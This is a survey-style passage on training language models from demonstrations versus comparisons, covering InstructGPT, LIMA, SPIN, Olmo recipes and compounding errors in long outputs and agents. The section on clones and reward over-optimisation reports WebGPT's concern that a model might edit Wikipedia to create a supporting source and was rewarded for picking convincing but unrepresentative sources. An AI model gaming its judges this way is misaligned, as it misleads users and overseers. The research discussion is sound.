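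The general theorem requires that both stages find the exact optimum and that the policies and reward models can express the same set of preferences. If there is a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, the network must also be able to represent the best possible policy. The result doesn't depend on the number of comparisons or how well they cover the possible answers.

The SPIN method treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison against an output from the model itself. Swamy and colleagues show that a simple version of SPIN gives the same average update as plain cloning. This version raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers the probability of the model's own sample. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the lowering cancels out when averaged over the model's samples.

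### Looking for the reason they differ

To see where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries, using Pythia language models. They used DPO for both the direct and two-stage methods, to rule out differences between training algorithms. For the direct method, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. For the two-stage method, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same clone. They then sampled 25 summaries per post and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

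GPT-4o, which acted as judge, preferred the two-stage version's summaries more often, with a lead of about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate. A round of the second method also improved a policy that had already trained on the comparisons directly, without any new human data. The team tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling keeps the policy closer to the clone | Use the same penalty in both routes | The gap remained |
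| Extra samples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly triple the sampled data by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train on summaries from a single model | A further round with the reward model still helped |

Another explanation is that reward models generalise better to new outputs. They did in the experiments, where a separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than the scores implied by a DPO policy, and chose better summaries in best-of-n. But both models had the same starting point and the same data, so it is unclear why the reward model learned more.

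### When judging is simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the rule for judging an output is often simpler than the rule for producing a good one. In their maze example, a judge needs only to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every junction. Someone could learn the judge's rule from a few good and bad paths, but those paths might not include most of the junctions.

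Large networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are big enough to represent both. The first stage therefore finds a fairly simple reward that fits the comparisons. The second finds a policy that does well under that reward, which rules out policies that fit the comparisons only by following some complicated pattern. Direct training has to search among all policies, including these. A further theorem shows that the two routes would again agree if direct training could be limited to the best policies for simple rewards and the policy network could represent the ideal result.

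DPO also fits a score, but divides it among the tokens of the answer. A good score for an early token must account for every way the answer might continue. Learning such scores amounts to learning how to produce the answer, so DPO doesn't benefit from a finished answer being simpler to judge than to produce.

Three experiments support this explanation. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging the summaries was fairly easy.

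In the second experiment, the models wrote summaries of only two words. Writing one involves so few decisions that it should be about as simple as judging one. A further round with the reward model raised the win rate by only about one percentage point.

The third experiment made judging harder by ranking summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the human-written summary they reproduce in order. Judging by this standard requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can also write it. The reward model brought no improvement. A second pass of direct DPO brought a small one, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

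### How far the explanation goes

The two-word experiment is weaker evidence than the ROUGE-L one because it changed both the length of the answers and the source of the comparisons, from humans to GPT-4o. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve, which would produce the same result.

The finding about small reward models doesn't fully agree with OpenAI's results. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries, doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, a larger gain than from doubling the number of comparisons. In WebGPT, doubling the reward model's size added about 0.4 points. Accuracy on comparisons and success in best-of-n are different measures, but the larger gain on summaries suggests that judging them is not trivial.

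Swamy and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule out the other explanations. For example, direct training has a real weakness, shown by the toy case in which DPO moves probability to an answer nobody has judged. They reply that adding a penalty against such shifts hasn't fully closed the gap in earlier studies. Their theory also assumes that one scale can describe everyone's preferences, but the preferences of a group of judges can violate that assumption.

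If their hypothesis is right, the gap should disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would determine the right choice everywhere. It didn't shrink over the range they tested. The gap should also be wider in tasks that need long plans, such as conversations with many turns.

This suggests asking how hard the output is to check when choosing between demonstrations and comparisons. Comparisons should help most when a judge can recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it, and least when checking an answer means working it out again.

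### A clone has no score to exploit

Cloning avoids over-optimisation of a reward model because it doesn't use one. Nakano and colleagues give the example of a model that can fill in web forms, which might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour once the model tried it by chance, even if no demonstrator had done it. WebGPT's browser couldn't submit forms, but the team noted a milder version of the problem, in which training rewarded the model for selecting sources that judges would find convincing, even if they didn't reflect the evidence fairly.

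Best-of-n keeps some of the clone's protection because it can only return an output that the clone has produced. An output with probability p under the clone therefore appears with probability at most n × p. If the clone would edit Wikipedia once in a million attempts, best-of-64 would do so at most once in about 15,600. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on individual outputs, because the KL penalty restricts only an average.

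Compounding errors can still lead an ordinary clone to behave in ways its demonstrator never would. The argument that imitation is safe therefore depends on the learner recognising when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design one that can ask for help. It starts with a list of candidate policies, each with a prior probability of being the demonstrator's. At each step it does the following:

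1. It updates the candidates' probabilities, using the actions the demonstrator has taken so far.
2. It keeps the leading candidates. A candidate stays if its probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it lets the demonstrator choose.

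Suppose two candidates remain, one that turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and another that turns each way with probability 0.5. The imitator turns left by itself with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator the other 20% of the time. If any remaining candidate gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without asking.

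As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the remaining candidates, the lowest probability can't exceed the true one. If the imitator asks with probability θ, then

probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × the demonstrator's probability

In the example, if the first candidate is the true one, the chance of turning right is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the demonstrator's. Small excesses like this could multiply over a long run, so the full proof needs more than this calculation. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of an event with the imitator, provided the event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout. Requests for help become rarer over time.

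A simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients illustrates the method. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

### What the guarantee assumes

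The proof makes no assumptions about the environment, which can be random and never needs to restart. This is a real advance on theories that allow a learner to crash and try again. Its requirements concern the demonstrator and the list of candidates:

- The demonstrator's policy must be on the list. In theory the list could include every computer program that runs within a certain time limit, but searching it would be impractical.
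- The developer must set α well below the prior probability of the true policy. Nobody knows which policy that is, so the developer has to estimate this probability.
- The demonstrator must always be available to act when the imitator asks. A fast-moving car may not leave time for that.

An ordinary cloned language model meets none of these conditions. It has one set of weights instead of a ranked list of candidates, and it doesn't hand control to a person when plausible policies disagree. So the theorem supports a particular cautious form of imitation, not behavioural cloning in general.

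The guarantee also limits only events that are unlikely when the demonstrator acts, so it offers little protection against mistakes the demonstrator makes often. Stiennon and colleagues give driving as an example where imitation could be more dangerous than learning from preferences, because people cause accidents and a car trained to drive as people prefer might be substantially safer than one trained to drive as they do.

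## Assistants trained on human-written answers

Summarising posts and researching questions are each a single task, but a general assistant gets far more kinds of request than demonstrations can cover. Its developers have to decide how many answers to collect and who should write them, and those decisions depend largely on what a model can learn from an answer.

### InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations

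*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations and then trained on comparisons. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' outputs. The contractors also wrote some of the prompts, and others came from customers using earlier versions of the model.

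| Training data | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning, no human labels | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

For each prompt in the ranking data, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs. Ranking K outputs produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36, and the whole set at least 199,000. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so it processed each prompt's comparisons as one batch instead.

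When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the cloned model's 73.4% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way, so the result doesn't just reflect the tastes of the people who produced that data.

But the two models had also learned from different kinds of prompts. The test prompts came from customers, who supplied 80% of the ranking prompts but only 11% of the demonstration prompts. The contractors' demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens with a median of 18, which may have taught the clone to be brief when customers wanted more. Some of the 73.4% may come from a better match to customers' requests rather than from the use of comparisons.

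A second result shows how much that match matters. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. People preferred the FLAN model to the clone of the contractors' demonstrations 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model 26.8% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and short factual questions. Such tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

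The comparison stage took about 12 times as much computation as fine-tuning on demonstrations, though both were small next to pretraining. It also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't fully restore those scores. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better, but some scores remained lower.

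### A thousand selected answers

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a much smaller set was enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, without any comparisons. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a research dataset. From Stack Exchange they kept only top-rated answers of moderate length that were not written in the first person. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

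Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The other models in the table also had different pretraining from LIMA, so the table is a poor test of learning from demonstrations against learning from comparisons. The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner, because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, using 52,000 machine-written examples. People tended to prefer LIMA's answers to Alpaca's.

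LIMA's thousand training answers were long and contained about 685,000 tokens in total. InstructGPT's 12,725 training demonstrations contained about 555,000, based on the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the totals are only roughly comparable, but LIMA's answers probably contained at least as much text as InstructGPT's demonstrations.

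Zhou and colleagues then varied the data, using a smaller LLaMA model and asking ChatGPT to grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Variety:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers also did better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.
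- **Quantity:** increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange answers up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The quantity test added more answers from a single source, so it shows that more answers of the same kind don't help. It didn't test the effect of having 16 times as many examples of new kinds of task.

Adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its conversation. The original data contained only single questions and answers, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. The version trained with the dialogues failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

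Zhou and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, their claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and only the format of its answers in later training. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model how conversation works, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining.

In 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples, the assistant refused a harmful request in full or in part. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, it recommended a drug when asked how to secretly sedate a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often led to a weak answer, and that the effort of writing such examples is hard to scale up.

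### Form and ability

People's preferences are a weak test of the hypothesis, because a judge can see at once that an answer is clear and well organised but often can't tell whether it is right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested ability directly. It compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics problems or questions that require combining several facts. The task-specific models did far better on their own tasks than the LIMA model.

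This rules out the strong version of the claim, that a thousand well-written general answers are enough to bring out whatever the model learned in pretraining. A weaker version could still be true, because a thousand worked problems are very few compared with the mathematics in a pretraining corpus, so they may mostly have taught the model to use methods it had already seen. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned the methods or only when to use them, but in either case a developer needs to give it examples of the task.

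The slogan remained in use after the 2023 debate. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and training on automatically checked tasks teaches judgment. This is a useful summary of what developers usually use each stage for, but the worked mathematics problems show that demonstrations can improve more than form.

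### Copying a stronger model's manner

Answers written by a stronger model are cheap and look excellent. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability a weaker model could learn from its answers. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. In targeted tests, however, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover heavily. They had learned to write fluent, confident, well-structured answers, and the crowd workers often missed the factual errors in them. Starting from a better pretrained model helped more than adding imitation data.

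LIMA's main results also relied on crowd workers, who could have missed the same flaws. *The False Promise* did find that the imitator improved at a task when the imitation data concentrated on it, which agrees with the later result on mathematics problems. The paper therefore doesn't rule out passing ability from one model to another. Developers have since come to rely heavily on model-written demonstrations.

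Paul Christiano, who later worked on InstructGPT, had given a more general reason for caution in his essay *Against mimicry* (2015). A system less capable than a person shouldn't always try to imitate them. It may be able to do the job in a simpler way that the person would never use, and training it to imitate doesn't reward it for finding one.

A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic might answer "What is 37 × 48?" with just "1,776". A weaker model might get this right if it wrote out 37 × 50 = 1,850 and then subtracted 74. The cloning loss penalises that working because the demonstration contains none, so the model learns to answer such questions immediately with a number of about four digits. A judge comparing a correct answer that showed its working with a wrong one that didn't would pick the correct one, so training on comparisons lets the model use a method that works for it.

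### Facts the model doesn't know

A demonstration can mislead a model even when it is true. Suppose a contractor writes that a little-known novelist was born in Graz. If nothing in the model's pretraining connects the two, the model can't learn from this example how to recall the fact. It can memorise the sentence, and it may learn to name a city when asked for the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about.

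Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a pretrained model a large set of factual questions many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how often it got them right. Facts it never got right counted as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets with different proportions of unknown facts.

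The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned them, their accuracy on other questions, including ones that the pretrained model could answer, fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this loss, because by then the model had fitted the known facts and few of the unknown ones. The best results came from including facts that the model got right some of the time, rather than training only on those it knew best.

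These results come from short factual questions, so they don't show how large the effect is in long answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it was given for unfamiliar examples in training. If those answers were "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer too.

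The right demonstration depends on what the model has learned, which the person writing it can't see. A reward avoids this problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so "I don't know" is the better response. With a 90% chance, answering earns 0.8 on average, so the model should answer. The same reward therefore suits models with different knowledge, but whoever sets it has to be able to recognise a wrong answer.

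Training on human comparisons solved only part of the problem for InstructGPT. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it sometimes accepted a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told contractors to reward humility. Comparisons, like demonstrations, can teach a model a manner, in this case sounding careful.

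### Comparisons made from demonstrations

A developer who has only demonstrations can still produce comparisons with SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which treats each demonstration as better than the model's own answer. SPIN starts from a behavioural clone. In each round, the model writes new answers and then trains on the resulting pairs with a loss like DPO's, using a copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference.

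The loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^(−β(d − m)))

where d is the change in the demonstration's log-probability since the round began, and m is the change for the model's own answer. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β = 1, if the demonstration becomes twice as likely and the model's answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

Inverse reinforcement learning for language models uses the same pairs as SPIN but fits a separate reward model to them, as RLHF does and DPO does not. Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter model trained by behavioural cloning on UltraChat, a large set of dialogues written by language models. The scores below come from MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions and a scale of 1 to 10.

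| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

Both methods improved on the clone after one round, without any new demonstrations or human judgements. The difference between them after that round was small for a test of 80 questions. In the second round, SPIN's score fell well below the clone's, while the inverse method's kept rising. Different settings might have prevented this drop, so it doesn't prove that SPIN always fails at this point. Several of the survey's authors also helped to develop the inverse method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

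The labels assume that the demonstrations are better than the model's own answers, which becomes less reliable as the model improves. A 7-billion-parameter clone probably does write worse answers than the larger model that supplied the demonstrations. Once its answers are about as good, the label no longer indicates quality, and the model may instead learn whatever superficial feature still distinguishes the two. LEOPARD's rule that good demonstrations always rank above the agent's play has the same limit.

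Artificial comparisons made from demonstrations can be combined with real ones. Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's judgements of answers, and another on the same judgements plus pairs made from UltraChat demonstrations. The extra pairs raised average accuracy from 71.15% to 72.63% on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, while accuracy fell slightly on the two kinds of chat question.

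### A reward hidden in the clone

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) go a step further and take the reward from the clone itself. They prove that fine-tuning on demonstrations is mathematically equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In this account, each token's log-probability can be written as

log-probability = reward + V after the token − V before it

where V depends only on the text so far. Summed over a whole answer, all the V terms cancel except the one for the prompt, which is the same for every answer. Ranking answers by their log-probability is therefore the same as ranking them by total reward.

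Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model trained to maximise them would learn to write very short answers. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that the model gave to the same token halfway through fine-tuning:

reward = log π(token, end of fine-tuning) − log π(token, halfway)

The team illustrates this with a question about overtime pay. A worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for the next five, for a total of $460. When the team changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a solution, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. Comparing the two whole solutions would only have shown which was better.

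The improvement comes from moving the clone further in the direction it was already going during the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose the clone gave two answers a probability of 50% each halfway through fine-tuning, and 60% and 40% at the end. Training against this reward with a KL penalty of β = 1 raises the first answer's probability to 69%. This second stage adds no information about which answer is right.

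Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations. They report that the extra stage consistently improved on the clone and did at least as well as SPIN. They guarantee much less, only that the true gain is at least the measured gain minus 2Hε, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's reward. For a 200-token answer and an error of 0.01, the measured gain has to exceed 4 to guarantee any improvement.

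The method could also reinforce the wrong behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn facts that are new to them late in fine-tuning, and this reward favours whatever the model learned late. If the demonstrations contain many unfamiliar facts, the reward might therefore encourage confident guessing.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and checked tasks in an open recipe

Most companies don't publish their training data, which makes it hard to know what each kind of data contributes. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes its release of the OLMo 2 models' weights, full training data, code and thousands of intermediate versions. The institute fine-tunes the models on demonstrations, then trains them with DPO on comparisons, and finally uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

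*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps this order and publishes separate data for each stage. The team trained two versions of one pretrained model: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which is meant for conversation.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | mathematics, code, following instructions, general conversation | adds examples of calling outside functions |
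| Comparisons | the same range of skills | conversations of several turns, with lengths adjusted to encourage concise answers |
| Reinforcement learning | the same range of skills | a final stage after DPO |

The team reports that Think improved at every stage, and that a longer final stage produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so the gains are cumulative. They show that comparisons and checked tasks still help after a large amount of cloning, but not whether the same effort put into more demonstrations would have helped as much. WebGPT's budget also left that question open.

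Many of the comparisons come from Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and marks the stronger model's answer as better. As in SPIN, the label depends on where an answer came from, so nobody has to read it. But both answers come from models other than the learner, so the labels don't gradually become wrong as the learner improves. The adjustment for length counters the bias towards long answers that preference training tends to cause.

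Other open recipes use a different order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes models' use of their internal representations, describes the recipe for Apertus 1.5, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers applied reinforcement learning straight after training on demonstrations, then DPO and a final alignment stage.

The Olmo team also released RL-Zero, a version that skips demonstrations and goes directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Earlier open experiments of this kind mostly used models whose pretraining data was secret, so researchers couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning had taught a skill or brought out something the model had already read. With Olmo 3 they can search the pretraining data, which is necessary for testing LIMA's claim about where a model's knowledge comes from.

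## Language models that continue their own mistakes

When developers fine-tune an assistant on demonstrations, the model learns to predict each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens. When the model answers a question, the earlier tokens in the answer are its own. If it puts a wrong date in its first sentence, it predicts every later sentence from text that includes that date. ALVINN had a similar problem when it drifted to the edge of the road, but a language model also reads a record of its own behaviour and can imitate it.

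*Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes two terms that papers often treat as the same. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on text written by others and having it continue its own text. Error propagation is the compounding error that can result from this mismatch.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed an early remedy. At each token during training, the model randomly receives either the true previous token or its own prediction of it. The true token is more likely at first, and the model's prediction becomes more likely later. Making one random choice for a whole sequence worked much worse, probably because early in training one wrong prediction led to more.

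Training a language model on recorded text lacks the expert corrections that DAgger provides. If the recorded text is "bread and butter" and the model predicts "fish" as the first word, the training target after "and" is still "butter". An expert labelling the model's own text, "fish and", could have written "chips".

Researchers have long disagreed about how much exposure bias matters for text. According to *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a 2019 study by He and colleagues concluded that the effect of exposure bias on language generation was less serious than most people believed.

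### The argument from exponential decay

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that models which write one token at a time are doomed to go wrong in long outputs. If each token is wrong with probability e, the chance that all n tokens are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With a per-token error probability of e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is free of errors 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens only 0.005% of the time.

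Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same formula has an encouraging side. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the manageable task ten times longer.

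Both readings assume that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs one. Dropping the last assumption changes the result a lot. If each step goes wrong with probability 0.001, but each later step has a 10% chance of correcting the mistake, the chance that the output is on track levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%, as it gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still bases its analysis on a distance measure under which later tokens never undo an earlier error.

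Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object instead that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims, and e_non, the error rate on the rest, falls towards zero as context accumulates. If k is 90 and the error rate on key tokens is 1%, the chance of a correct answer is about 40%. It stays there only if a longer answer needs no further key decisions. If 9% of all tokens are always key, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them and succeeds 0.01% of the time, which is exponential decay again. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than n, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

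### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "stone" stands for 12 and "grape" for −40, a model given "stone" and then "grape" should reply 12 and then −28.

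The models were Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% on each turn, it would have done so 86% of the time.

The team also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy still fell as the turns went on.

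Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting long. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on their first turn, so length explained some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

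Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but size alone did not prevent self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the number of planted errors increased.

This behaviour makes sense for a system trained to predict text. If 95% of the writers in the training data are careful and get 1% of their sums wrong, while the other 5% are careless and get 30% wrong, a good predictor with no history to go on assigns a 2.5% chance to an error. One wrong sum makes it 61% likely that the writer is careless, which raises the expected error rate to 19%, and a second wrong sum raises it to 29%. This inference is sound when somebody else wrote the sums, but when the model wrote them itself, it makes further mistakes more likely. Sinha and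 colleagues give a related explanation for why scale does not help: larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of whatever they read.

### What changed when the models reasoned first

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons but don't separate their effects. The first is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right, rather than only to continue text. The second is that the history didn't include their reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their old answers in the new turn.

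Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not stop accuracy from falling as the history got worse. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was not enough either. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text used up its context window sooner, and some models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on anything older.

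Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, could add more than 100. In the team's tests of leading 2025 models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 came next with 432.

### Planted errors and natural ones

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured repair directly. They took correct solutions by nine open reasoning models, cut each one off at five different points, and inserted something disruptive, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times from the damaged text.

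Most models reached the right answer in a majority of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. Early disruptions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Two 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a formula that assumes errors are never repaired.

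Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt before any disruption, and the share rose sharply just after a disruption. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, keeping its meaning, the share fell to about 8%. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting false statements. Tidying worked solutions before using them as demonstrations could therefore remove the phrases that lead to a correction, although the experiment changed text during generation rather than training data.

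Repair also takes extra tokens. After a wrong step, QwQ-32B's reasoning was 16% longer than the original. Random text made the smallest model's reasoning nearly eight times as long.

These results probably overstate how well the models recover from mistakes, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. A different model wrote the planted errors, so they may have stood out. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model detected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes correcting a planted mistake from silently bypassing it. If the model bypassed the mistake, its written reasoning did not determine the answer.

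When a model's own error leads it astray, the error is harder to undo than a planted one. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took a small Qwen3 reasoning model's failed attempts at math competition problems, cut each attempt at ten points, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the paper's examples, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing. If so, a strong model's success at fixing planted errors won't show how well it handles its own.

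### Agents with a record of their failures

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, and its history contains its own actions and the tools' outputs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are subjective, as they acknowledge, so controlled tests are more informative.

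*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls that fail. The probability the models gave the failing call, out of four candidate actions, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the history included the call and its error message. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the call's exact words in the history accounted for 83% of the effect.

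Telling the model not to repeat the failed call did not reduce the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

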